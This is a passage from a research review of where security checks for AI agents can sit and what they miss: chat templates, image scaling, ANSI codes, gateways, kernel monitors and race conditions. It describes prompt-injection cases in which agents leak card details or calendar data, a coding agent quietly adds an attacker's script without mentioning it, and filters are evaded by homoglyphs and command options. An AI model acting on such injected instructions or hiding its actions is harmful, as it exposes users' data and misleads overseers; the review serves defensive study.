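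None of the tested defences checked the agent's actions, though doing so could have helped against some of these attacks. In one demonstration, an agent shopping on a mock website used a tool for running code in the browser to send the customer's card details to the attacker. It did this in all four trials with the trigger. A limit on which addresses the browser could contact might have stopped the theft, wherever the instruction came from.

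In another demonstration, a coding agent was building a web page when a request to make the page ready for production triggered the attack. The agent added a link to the attacker's script and didn't mention it in its explanation. Writing that file was part of the agent's job, so a permission rule would have had to allow the edit. The attack took effect only when someone opened the finished page.

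Checking the template before anyone runs the model is more promising, but isn't yet common. The researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and its security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and the templates contained neither. Developers can compare a template with the original publisher's version, though this also flags the harmless changes that many organisations make. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million model files in the format the researchers studied, but these contained only 3,130 different templates. Reviewing each template once looks feasible for a company of Hugging Face's size. The attack matters less to people who use a model through its developer's own service, because they don't load a template from a stranger.

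Fogel and colleagues also added safety instructions to templates as a defense. Together with a safety-oriented prompt, these raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, and the models refused none of the harmless ones. The researchers call the template a natural enforcement point, but its instructions, like any others given to the model, can't block an action.

Attackers can also exploit a benign template by imitating its markers. If a user's message or a web page contains text resembling a marker, the model may treat the words after it as the operator's instructions or as its own earlier reply. Fogel and colleagues cite *ChatInject*, which found that injected instructions succeeded more often when attackers wrote them in the template's format.

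Keeping the template secret doesn't help much. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes how to infer which of several published templates a model uses by sending it a specially constructed message. Changing the template can make the model's answers worse. When the researchers retrained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to use another model's template, its score on a general test of its answers fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

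Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type part of a command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) argues that skills have no such separation, since the skill author's instructions and the data they work on both reach the model as ordinary text. Chat templates come closer because they label each message, but the labels are in the same sequence as the messages, so they can't guarantee the same separation.

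### Images and text that change on the way

Preprocessing can also introduce instructions that weren't visible in the user's input. Many systems shrink large images before giving them to a model. Shrinking combines neighbouring pixels into one, and some of those pixels affect the result more than others. An attacker who knows how the pixels are weighted can adjust the influential ones so that text appears only in the smaller image. The idea goes back to a 2020 paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware*.

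*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) demonstrates this attack on Google's Gemini CLI. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the harness offered no preview of the smaller version that the model received. The model read the text in that version and used a tool server from Zapier, which connects online services, to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The server's default configuration approved every tool call automatically. Requiring confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the email.

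The same technique worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone, on Gemini's website and on Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image even though the model received the smaller one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. An attacker must first work out which method a system uses to shrink images, which Trail of Bits did by sending test patterns. The company would prefer systems to limit the size of uploads and not shrink them at all, and it advises against relying on a less vulnerable shrinking method. If a system must alter an image, the company recommends showing the user the result. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the same researchers' talk at Black Hat Europe, extends the concern to changes made to audio.

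Text can also look different to a person and a model. Terminals, the text windows where many coding agents run, interpret certain character codes as instructions about colour or position. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows that these codes can make part of a tool description invisible on the screen while the model still reads it. Version 0.2.76 of Claude Code didn't filter out the codes, so a user who asked for the full description and read everything on the screen could still have missed an attack hidden this way.

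An automatic filter can fail in the same way. Suppose it searches for a forbidden word, and an attacker writes the word with a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. The filter finds no match, but the model may well interpret the word as intended. Converting such letters before the search would solve this problem, but the filter would then check a different text from the one the model receives, and a conversion that discards too much could hide something else. A classifier that divides text into different tokens from the model's could also interpret the same characters differently.

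Mismatches of this kind also affect checks on what the model writes. Claude Code lets a developer forbid the agent from starting a helper agent with a particular model. The harness compares the rule with the exact text of the request, so a rule containing the short name "opus" doesn't match a request that gives the full name of the helper's model. For commands in PowerShell, the Windows command language, Claude Code converts common abbreviations to the full name before comparing them, so the rule covers the abbreviations too.

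### What to check, and when

A filter can avoid these mismatches by reading the input in its final form, after the harness has pasted in command output, the template has added its text and the system has resized any images. If the input changes again, the filter has to recheck it. Claude Code applies a similar principle to tool calls in auto mode. According to Anthropic, if a hook changes a call after the classifier has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the call because the verdict applied to the earlier version.

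A check on the final input comes too late for an embedded command, however, because the command has already run. Any preprocessing step that runs a command needs a check on that command beforehand. Scanning the final text of the altered Clawsights skill would have revealed little, since Claude Code had already replaced the commands with their output. Cursor already lets developers register hooks that run before the agent's shell commands, and the Cursor user sensibly suggests sending embedded commands through the same hooks. The output would still need scanning, because even a harmless command can return text written by a stranger.

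The harness can't always inspect the final input. If a provider's servers resize an image or apply the chat template, the harness on the developer's computer has only the earlier version. The provider then has to run the check itself or send back the altered input. Trail of Bits asks for previews of the altered input even in command-line tools and programming interfaces, where users have been least likely to get them.

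## Where can a check stand, and which actions does it miss there?

When the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness may carry it out itself, start another program or pass the request to a tool server. Any of these can trigger further actions that were not in the call. Where a check runs determines which of these actions it covers and how much information it gets about each one.

### Five places for a check

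Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a project's tests passing, and one test file, written by a stranger, also reads a password file and uploads it.

A check on the text the model reads can use the developer's request, any files the agent has opened and the output of earlier commands. This position gives the most information about what the developer wanted. But if the agent runs a test without reading it first, nothing in the text shows that the test will open a password file.

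A hook or wrapper around each tool receives the tool's name and arguments, often with some record of the session. Here it would receive an ordinary command to run the tests. It can block that command, but once the command runs, the hook or wrapper gets no information about what the test file does.

Even an ordinary command can do more than its name suggests. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* describes a coding agent that ran test commands without asking the developer for approval because they were on its list of safe commands. One of these commands had an option to run the tests through another program. An injected instruction could use that option to start programs that weren't on the list, including one that fetched code from the internet.

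Another agent filtered out the best-known options of this kind. The researchers got past the filter by using one permitted program to write a file and another to execute it. Command-line programs have hundreds of options between them, so a developer is unlikely to find every dangerous one. Trail of Bits prefers a separate handler for each tool, which marks the model's input so that the program can't interpret it as an option. It recommends a sandbox over either filtering or handlers.

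A wrapper also has to run where the agent can't alter it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways to defeat a safety library that shares a process with the agent's code. Even if the library has no bugs, the agent's code can leave it out, replace its checking function, or change the verdict before the rest of the program reads it.

A gateway is a separate program between the harness and its tool servers. It receives the whole request, including the arguments, and the agent's process can't rewrite the gateway's code. It would miss the malicious test because the harness runs shell commands itself instead of sending them through the gateway. Tool servers that the harness starts on the same machine can also bypass it.

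A network proxy relays outgoing connections, so it could catch the upload. How much it can inspect depends on whether it decrypts the traffic. It misses purely local actions, such as deleting a folder, and a program can bypass it unless something else blocks direct connections.

The remaining position is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a connection, and each such request is a system call. A check here can catch the test file opening the password file, whichever tool or script started it. But a system call doesn't show why the program made it. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker look the same at this level, because both are connections to a numerical address, usually with encrypted contents.

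### Fifteen paths and eight designs

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, describes eight designs for placing checks, and works out what each design does about each path.

They call a path "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point, "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter that refuses every direct connection, and "bypassed" if neither is true. "Checked" therefore means only that the check can give a verdict, which may be wrong. The test command in Trail of Bits' example would count as checked.

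The table below shows how many paths each design checks or prevents. It leaves out paths whose outcome depends on how a particular system is set up.

| Design | Where the check is | Paths checked | Paths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | A gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the protocol of the web | 1 | 0 |
| T2 | As T1, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 |
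| T3 | As T2, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 |
| T4 | The harness's own permission rules | 5 | 0 |
| T5 | As T4, with a gateway for HTTP tool servers | 5 | 0 |
| T6 | A policy engine inside the harness, where it sends out tool calls | 5 | 0 |
| T7 | The operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 |

The harness's permission rules cover tools that run inside the harness, commands it starts, and calls to tool servers over three kinds of connection. Five other paths bypass every design except the one in the kernel:

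- The code of a tool inside the harness reads or writes a file directly.
- The agent's code contacts another program on the same machine, which acts for it or passes the data on.
- The harness hands a job to a scheduler or background service, which runs it later.
- A process continues after the tool call that started it has returned.
- A tool server sends a request back to the harness, for example to have the model answer something.

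A kernel check may not cover all five. A scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent's process, so the check covers a scheduled job only if the job later triggers something the check monitors. The check also misses tools that work entirely in the harness's memory, because they make no system call that would reveal them, but the harness's permission rules cover those tools.

Claude Code can refuse a file edit under a permission rule before the editing tool runs, although Toyoda and colleagues list its file-editing tools as an example of direct operations that permission rules miss. Their example makes more sense if it refers to what the tool's code does after the call is allowed, since the harness doesn't check each file operation separately.

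Combining designs below the kernel can increase a check's coverage. The table from Toyoda and colleagues shows that permission rules miss direct network connections and that T2 prevents them, so a team that used both would stop more than with either alone. Their conclusion that combining designs adds information but no coverage is true of the five paths above, but not in general.

A kernel check has wide coverage but records little context. For example, it can show that a process opened a file and what started that process, but not which tool or session was involved. It also picks up events from unrelated programs on the machine. Toyoda and colleagues therefore suggest pairing a check in the harness with one in the kernel. They also classified several dozen existing systems and found that most use designs with narrower coverage, and that gateways were the largest group.

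### One background process under each design

Suppose the agent runs a command that starts a web server for testing and leaves it running. The tool call returns after a second. Ten minutes later the server, whose code came from a stranger, overwrites a file in the developer's home folder and tries to send a copy to an outside address.

Under T0, both actions succeed. A gateway (T1) doesn't change this, because neither starting the web server nor anything it does later is a call to a tool server. T2 blocks direct connections from any process the agent has started, so it should stop the copy from leaving, but the server still overwrites the file. T3 also sends traffic for local tool servers through the gateway, but this web server isn't a tool server, so T3 doesn't prevent the overwrite either.

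Under T4, the harness applies its permission rules when the agent asks to run the command, and the developer may get a prompt and read it carefully. The process then runs by itself, and the harness doesn't check the rules again when the process accesses the file. T5 adds a gateway that the process never uses. The policy engine in T6 can inspect the command's arguments when the harness starts the command, but not what the process does ten minutes later. A stricter rule could forbid background processes, but that would make some ordinary development work impossible.

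Under T7, a kernel check that monitors file writes can intercept the overwrite no matter how long ago the tool call ended. The check has access to the file's path and the process's history but not to the developer's request, so it can block the write only if its policy already protects that file or restricts that process.

### What the runs measured

Toyoda and colleagues derived all of these outcomes by analysis and never ran a background process to test them. They measured four of the fifteen paths: direct operations by a tool's code, direct network connections, calls to tool servers over HTTP, and calls to local tool servers through a pipe. These account for 32 of the 120 combinations of path and design. They measured one of the five paths that only the kernel can cover, and none of the combinations that depend on a system's set-up.

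The existing measurements come from a script that replays fifteen fixed actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, so every run contains the same actions. Before the replay, the script tries something the policy must deny and continues only if the check refuses. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. The researchers compare this record with the check's log so that a product isn't credited with blocking an action that took effect anyway.

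The results for the designs below the kernel matched the table. T1 checked only the HTTP tool calls, T2 also prevented two direct network connections, and T3 also covered the local tool servers. T5, which combined the harness's permission rules with a gateway, checked all seven tool-server calls. The other eight actions, including writing files, starting processes and reading credentials, took effect unchecked.

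The kernel run, which used ActPlane, a product that enforces rules in the kernel, differed from the table. ActPlane checked seven of the fifteen actions, killing one process as it started and allowing the other six. It missed all seven tool-server calls, although the table lists those paths as checked, and one network message, because it had no hook for that kind of traffic. Toyoda and colleagues explain that the table gives the most a kernel check could cover, while a real product covers only the events it hooks into. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions they tried.

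ActPlane missed the tool-server calls that T5 checked, but checked seven of the eight actions that T5 missed. Running both should cover fourteen of the fifteen actions, though no run combined them. These measurements are the paper's best support for pairing the two positions.

The list of paths could also be incomplete. The researchers drew it up in discussion with two language models, with each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's. The replay can't show how often agents take each path, either.

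### How much is complete mediation?

A claim of full coverage depends heavily on how the paths from agent to system are counted. Son built Anima OS, an experimental operating system whose kernel checks an agent's tool calls, and at first claimed that the kernel mediated all 123 paths. In July 2026 Son withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the kernel mediated 43.

Ten of the other sixteen need no verdict, since they only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six are system calls that reach a protected resource and have no check yet, including calls that fetch data, store data and send messages. The kernel therefore mediates 43 of the 49 paths that need a verdict, or 88%. That percentage is a poor measure of safety, because an attacker who can use one of the six doesn't need any other path. Son also counts only direct calls from the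 agent to the system, which leaves out attacks on the kernel itself. The revised paper names the six calls, which is more useful to someone deploying the system than the original figure of 100%.

### Reading the text or checking the action

Even when a check covers a path, the designer has to decide what the check should judge. It can look for malicious instructions in the text the model reads, or compare the model's proposed action with what the user asked for.

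*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from an automated search. A language model proposes a safety policy and the code to enforce it, tests measure how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, and the results guide the next proposal. The researchers ran the search separately for five models in three settings (a file system, a finance application and customer service for a telephone company), producing fifteen harnesses.

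All fifteen check actions, but only two also inspect incoming text for attacks, and both protect Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hardest model in the study to attack. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the text inspector being an isolated copy of the model it protects. If the model would follow an attacker's instruction, its copy will probably fail to detect it.

In one finance test, a malicious tool description led the agent to sell 45 shares when the user had asked it to buy them. The harness never detected the malicious text, but it rejected the sale because selling contradicted the user's request. Catching some attacks requires checking several steps together. Selling an asset and paying an outside account may each be legitimate, but together they can empty a customer's account, so another harness blocked whichever action would complete the pair.

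The harnesses helped weaker models most. On DeepSeek V4-Flash, injected instructions succeeded in 61.0% of tests without a defence and 11.4% with the searched harnesses. On Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 7.6% to 1.0%. Across all fifteen, the agents completed an average of 79.8% of their legitimate tasks, compared with 83.1% without a defence. The search sometimes improved a harness by removing part of it. For example, it removed a general safety instruction from one telephone-company harness that had stopped no attack the specific checks missed and had reduced task completion by ten percentage points.

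Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that comparing the action with the trusted request works for every model. Their results support this better for injected instructions than for harmful user requests, where the request is itself the attack. With DeepSeek V4-Flash in the file system, 74.3% of these harmful requests still succeeded under the searched harness, down from 94.3%. Each figure comes from 35 tests, so one test changes it by almost three points. The search also shows only which mechanisms survived. It didn't compare text inspection with action checks while holding everything else equal.

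### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

An action check can apply fixed rules or use a language model's verdict. Hegelich and colleagues compared the two with ActiveSecHarness, their reference monitor design for coding agents. Its rules test measurable properties, such as which file a path really leads to, which IP address a website's name resolves to, and how large an archive becomes as it unpacks.

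The test set has 132 attacks and 120 harmless calls. The researchers also tried simple text patterns and a four-billion-parameter language model that they asked to answer "block" or "allow".

| Check | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls refused | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | 7.1 microseconds |
| Small language model | 100% | 98.3% | 142.3 milliseconds |
| Fixed rules, first test | 93.9% | 0% | 31.5 microseconds |
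| Fixed rules, after additions | 100% | 0% | 31.5 microseconds |

The small model's perfect score on attacks means little because it refused 250 of the 252 calls. It also took about 4,500 times as long as the fixed rules. Running both and letting the rules decide eliminated the false refusals, but the delay remained and the model had no effect on the verdict.

The fixed rules missed eight attacks in the first test, catching 93.9%. Three of the eight would have done nothing, because the sandbox doesn't interpret commands the way a shell does. The other five exposed real gaps, such as an unquoted cloud password and scripts inside image files. The researchers wrote five more rules for these cases and reran the test, this time catching 100%. That result shows that the new rules work on the cases they were written for, so the original 93.9% is a better guide to how the system would handle an unfamiliar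 attack. Even that may be too high, because the same team designed the rules and the test set. The test also used prepared records instead of calls from a live agent. Hegelich and colleagues concede that a stronger model or a better prompt would refuse far fewer harmless calls.

Son's tests of Anima OS suggest the opposite. Its checks include a language model with seven billion parameters, which the kernel uses to judge whether a tool call is dangerous. On 101 calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full system caught 30 of 37 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the model, the remaining rules caught only 10 dangerous calls. The model check took 358 milliseconds per call, while the other layers together took about 11 microseconds.

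The two results are compatible. Much of Hegelich and colleagues' test set consists of attacks with a concrete sign that a rule can detect, such as an archive that unpacks outside its folder. Son's test set includes deception and subtly worded requests, where the danger lies in the purpose of the call, and Son's rules mostly checked word patterns and access levels. Fixed rules seem the better choice when somebody can state exactly what must not happen; otherwise, a model may be worth its cost and errors.

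Rules that judge one call at a time can also miss attacks in which every step is within the agent's permissions. Hegelich and colleagues tested twelve five-step attacks, and even an idealised policy for the task missed four of them for this reason. In one of the four, an agent read a secret and wrote an encoded version to a notes file, and a second agent then sent the notes to an approved website. A cruder policy, which locked most actions once the agent had read anything from outside, stopped all twelve attacks but also ten of twelve legitimate workflows. ActiveSecHarness labels each file by where its contents came from and whether they are sensitive. With these labels, it stopped all twelve attacks and none of the legitimate workflows, again on tests that its designers wrote.

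### Pausing before the code runs

Checks on software installation have to come before the install, because installing a package can run its author's code immediately. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents projects whose setup instructions had been altered to name the wrong package, an untrusted package server or a version with known flaws. The agents' only task was to set up the project.

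In one test, the instructions pointed to an untrusted package server on the same machine. Claude Opus 4.8 caught this in all ten runs through Claude Code, but in only nine of thirty through GitHub's Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference to Claude Code pausing for approval before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on its suspicions. In the runs where the model caught the problem, it downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that the package collected passwords and keys.

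The experiment shows that the harness matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pausing, because switching harnesses also changes the system prompt and the tools. Another test had the opposite result. When the untrusted server was on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in all ten runs through Copilot CLI and in none through Claude Code. The researchers attribute this to Copilot CLI's security-focused system prompt.

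A warning after installation comes too late to stop an attacker's code that runs during installation. In the tests with misleading package names, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they pointed out the problem afterwards. In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it all ten times when the user asked for a security review. The model could recognise the attack but had not checked for it before installing. A late warning is more useful for a package with a known flaw, which may do no harm until the program uses the faulty part.

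Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook that examines an installation command before the shell runs it. The hook compares package names with known ones, looks for untrusted servers and searches a database of known flaws. It caught ten of eleven attacks. It missed the one in which an error message suggested a real but unrelated package, because it couldn't distinguish installing that package from a legitimate installation. Every agent refused that suggestion without the hook's help, but none refused the versions with known flaws, which the hook caught.

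The researchers built the hook for these same eleven attacks, so ten out of eleven isn't an estimate of how it would do on new ones. The hook also reads the command, so it doesn't cover installation commands that name no package and tell the installer to fetch whatever the project's files list. The researchers suggest that a production version should check the final set of packages, which would move the check closer to the effect.

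### Adding the purpose back

If the harness has an action's purpose and the kernel has its details, a system could pass this information between them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes one component that evaluates each action using full information about the session and about who delegated what to whom. Controls on the network, user identities, machines and data then enforce its decisions. The component can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. It can allow, deny, pause, modify, defer or undo an action, refer it to a person, or narrow the agent's powers.

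Checking at seven points gives the system more chances to intervene, but the checks have to reach consistent decisions. A background process runs outside the agent's ordinary sequence of steps, so stopping it would depend on the machine's controls. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees but does not formally prove them. The component that makes decisions has been built and takes a few microseconds per verdict, but Tallam leaves testing the whole system with a live agent to future work.

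AgentBouncer, the system by Joos and Pradel, connects the two kinds of information. When a tool makes a system call, the kernel passes it to AgentBouncer before carrying it out. A list of 60 rules allows routine requests, such as reading shared program files. For most others, a language model receives the system call together with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. If the need is doubtful, the model must be more certain that the request is safe. AgentBouncer stores these verdicts for the rest of the run, so repeated requests don't need another model call.

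AgentBouncer can therefore give the same system call different verdicts depending on the user's task. It allows the agent to edit the shell's start-up file if the user asked it to change the shell's settings, but denies the same edit if the task was to update a project's description.

In one test, a malicious tool checked a software patch, as advertised, but also deleted a system file containing group passwords. The tool call looked harmless, so checks that examined only tool calls either let it through or blocked so much else that the agent couldn't work. A monitor that watched system events detected the deletion, but killed the process only after the file had been deleted. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its task.

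Across 340 attacks, the success rate fell from 99.41% without supervision to 10.59% (36 attacks) with AgentBouncer. When not under attack, the supervised agent solved 72.94% of its tasks, about the same as without AgentBouncer. Supervision added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task. Most of the other defences tested let through far more attacks, and the only one with a similar attack success rate left the agent unable to do most of its work. Joos and Pradel assembled the attack set themselves, partly from an existing benchmark.

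AgentBouncer needs a second position for network traffic because a system call shows only a numerical address. It forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and gives the model the full address and contents. It allows all connections within the machine, on the grounds that they can't carry data out. Toyoda and colleagues' list suggests a possible exception, a local program that passes data on. This would matter only if that program's own traffic didn't have to go through AgentBouncer.

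Giving the judging model more context also gives attackers a way to influence it. In some of the tests, the malicious instruction was part of the task description, which the judging model also reads. Such an instruction can't change what a fixed kernel rule blocks, but the rule also can't distinguish a requested edit from an unwanted one.

Background processes remain hard to check even here, because AgentBouncer discards the details of a tool call once the call returns. If the web server from the earlier example tries to overwrite a file ten minutes later, the kernel may still be able to hold the request, but the model would have no tool call to compare it with, or would compare it with an unrelated one.

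## Can an action go wrong between the check and its execution?

A check can have accurate facts about an action, give the right verdict and still fail to prevent harm, because the situation can change before the action runs. For instance, someone could save a customer's data in the folder "build" just after a check has approved deleting the folder. A harness can also start an action before the check has reached a verdict.

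### A file name that comes to mean another file

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws to two early research projects on operating-system security. It defines them as flaws in which a program checks that an object has some property, then acts as if the object still had that property after it has lost it.

Their main example comes from Unix. A privileged program, which can open any file on the computer, has to save data in a file that an ordinary user names. It should write only to files the user could already change, so it first checks with the operating system whether the user may write to the named file. If so, it opens the file.

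Both steps use the same name, but the operating system looks it up separately each time. Between the two lookups, the user can delete the harmless file and attach its name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file for writing, although it checked the user's permission only for the harmless one. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw in their session logging.

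An attacker can exploit such a flaw only if the program leaves an interval between check and use, and someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that interval. A file name is a path through a series of folders, so there may be many places to make the change. Let *w(x)* be true if an untrusted user can change what *x* refers to during the interval. For a file *f* inside folders *d₁* to *dₙ*:

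*w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f)* = *w(d₁)* or *w(d₂)* or … or *w(dₙ)* or *w(f)*

Protecting the file alone is not enough if an attacker can replace a folder in its path. Bishop and Dilger built a tool that searches source code for risky pairs of steps, and it found a previously unreported flaw. They also showed that no such tool can give a definite answer in every case.

A Unix program can refer to a file by its path or by a file descriptor, a number that the operating system returns when the program opens the file. Another process can change which file a path leads to, but it can't redirect a descriptor that the program already holds.

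### When the check and the kernel read separately

The same flaw later turned up in security tools. Many of them used system-call wrappers, which intercept a program's requests to the kernel and allow or block them. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the problems that came up in building one such tool, Janus.

When a program asked to open a file, Janus paused the request, read the file name from the program's memory and compared it with a policy. If the policy allowed the file, the kernel resumed the request and read the name from memory again. Another process or thread with access to the same memory could replace the name between the two readings, and the kernel would then open a file that Janus had not checked.

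Adding prohibitions repeatedly failed to fix this kind of problem, partly because of symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. A program forbidden to create links to protected files could still rename an existing link. If it was forbidden to rename links, it could still rename a folder containing one. Refusing to open links covered only the last part of a path, and any earlier part could also be a link.

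Four years later, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson attacked three wrapper systems and succeeded against all three. Of the 23 wrappers supplied with one system, 16 had at least one flaw of this kind. Some attacks falsified records instead of bypassing a prohibition, so the kernel ran one command while the wrapper logged another. In others, the wrapper replaced a risky argument with a safe one, and the attacker changed it again before the kernel read it.

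Watson's explanation is relevant to any check described as a reference monitor. A wrapper and the kernel code that carries out the call work separately, and nothing ensures that they read the same values. The wrapper still seems to meet Anderson's three requirements, since it runs inside the kernel's protection, intercepts every call and is fairly small.

Current tools still face this problem. Aqua Security's *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions* warns that Tracee, a Linux monitoring tool, may report that a harmless command ran when the monitored program had substituted another. Tracee can therefore also record events at the kernel's own security checks. The problem would be worse for a monitor that holds a system call while a language model judges it, as AgentBouncer does, unless the kernel then uses the exact values the model judged.

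### Why agents leave more time

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for agents that operate a web browser. Let *s₁* be the state of the page when the agent looks at it and *s₂* its state when the agent acts. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when:

*s₁* ≠ *s₂* and Bind(*a*, *s₁*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s₂*)

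The second inequality matters more, because a page can change a lot without affecting the action. Suppose the agent decides to click a "Continue Reading" button at a certain point on the screen. A new advertisement at the bottom of the page doesn't change what the click does. But if a subscription offer appears on top of the button, clicking at that point accepts the offer.

In the fastest of Watson's targets, the gap between check and use was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or less than five microseconds on the machine used. Jiang and colleagues put a single step of model reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds, at least a million times as long. The page keeps running its own scripts during that step, and browsers give an agent no general way to pause it. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load late and cover the spot where the agent was about to click, even with no attacker involved.

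Agents that use other tools have a similar gap between one tool call and the next. For example, someone might edit a bill after an agent reads the amount but before it pays. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this pattern in AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks. They hand-labelled the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. The labelled set, TOCTOU-Bench, shows how common the opportunity is in such tasks, but the researchers didn't attack the agent to see how often it led to harm.

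They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that stops risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The monitor used only the tools' descriptions, not the user's request.

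The remaining defence merges two tools into one, so that the second call follows the first without another round of model reasoning. In a simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. It suits cases where the second call needs no new judgement. If an agent must read a message before deciding whether to forward it, a merged tool can't do both steps unless someone has written the decision into the tool.

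With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is oddly low given that 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. They may have counted vulnerable runs with the automatic monitor, which catches 14% of vulnerable plans. That would be about eight of the 55, or 12% of all 66 tasks. In that case, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

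### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine web pages they built and five real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets. Their benchmark, DynWeb, covers three kinds of change. The layout can shift, for example when a pop-up covers a button. A value can change, for example when a ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided to pay up to $600. Something can also expire, such as a one-time password.

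Seven agents failed in all fourteen cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, handled every layout change but failed whenever a value changed or something expired. They identify a button by the page's code, so a pop-up on top of it doesn't redirect the action. Most of the seven click a point on the screen. One of them, Midscene, can read the page's code but still clicks by position, so it made the same mistakes as agents that work only from screenshots.

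Some of these failures are more serious than others. Buying a ticket over the user's limit costs money, whereas in two real-world cases the agent only reported a share or bitcoin price that was a few seconds old. An expired password usually causes a failed login rather than a harmful action. It also fits the formal definition only loosely, since the agent still types the same code into the same box. The benchmark records whether the mismatch occurred but doesn't score the harm.

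The researchers then added a check just before each action. While the model is thinking, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. If anything has changed by the time the agent is ready to act, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers tested the check on one agent, OpenAI's sample application, running each case ten times. The agent failed in all fourteen cases without the check and in none with it. Warning the agent in its prompt to watch for changes made no measurable difference, probably because the model still had to decide from an old picture of the page.

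The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. The score doesn't measure how much legitimate work the check interrupted, because every test page changed in a way that mattered, so cancelling the action was always acceptable. Ordinary pages also refresh advertisements and counters unrelated to the task, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these refreshes can cause needless interruptions.

### A short window can still be open

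Checking the page just before acting still leaves about 0.13 seconds in which the page can change. Even a window this short may not be safe, because whether an attacker can exploit it depends on more than its length.

In 2004, Drew Dean and Alan Hu tried to protect the Unix file check by making the race very hard to win. Their program checked permission and opened the file several times, and confirmed that it got the same file each time. With *k* extra rounds, an attacker had to switch the file at the right moment 2*k* + 1 times in a row. If each switch succeeds with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability of about *p*²ᵏ⁺¹. Dean and Hu measured *p* at no more than 0.0014 on single-processor machines. They suggested seven extra rounds, which they estimated would keep an attacker's chance below one in a million billion.

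In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues beat the seven-round version in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. The attacker chooses the file name, so the researchers used names that led through long chains of folders, which the computer had to fetch from disk. While the privileged program waited for the disk, the attacker had plenty of time to make each switch. The operating system also records when a program last followed a link, so the attacker could tell when each step had begun. Dean and Hu's figure for *p* came from an attacker who had to guess. For an attacker who could slow the program down and follow its progress, *p* was close to 1, so winning fifteen races in a row was not much harder than winning one. Borisov and colleagues concluded that privileged programs should never use that permission check.

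Watson's results also support this: attacks succeeded every time in two wrapper systems, even though the gap in one was more than ten times as long as in the other. New hardware can also help an attacker. Wei and Pu explain in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat* that people had long considered file races low-risk because an attack depended on lucky scheduling, but that on a machine with several processors it depends much less on luck.

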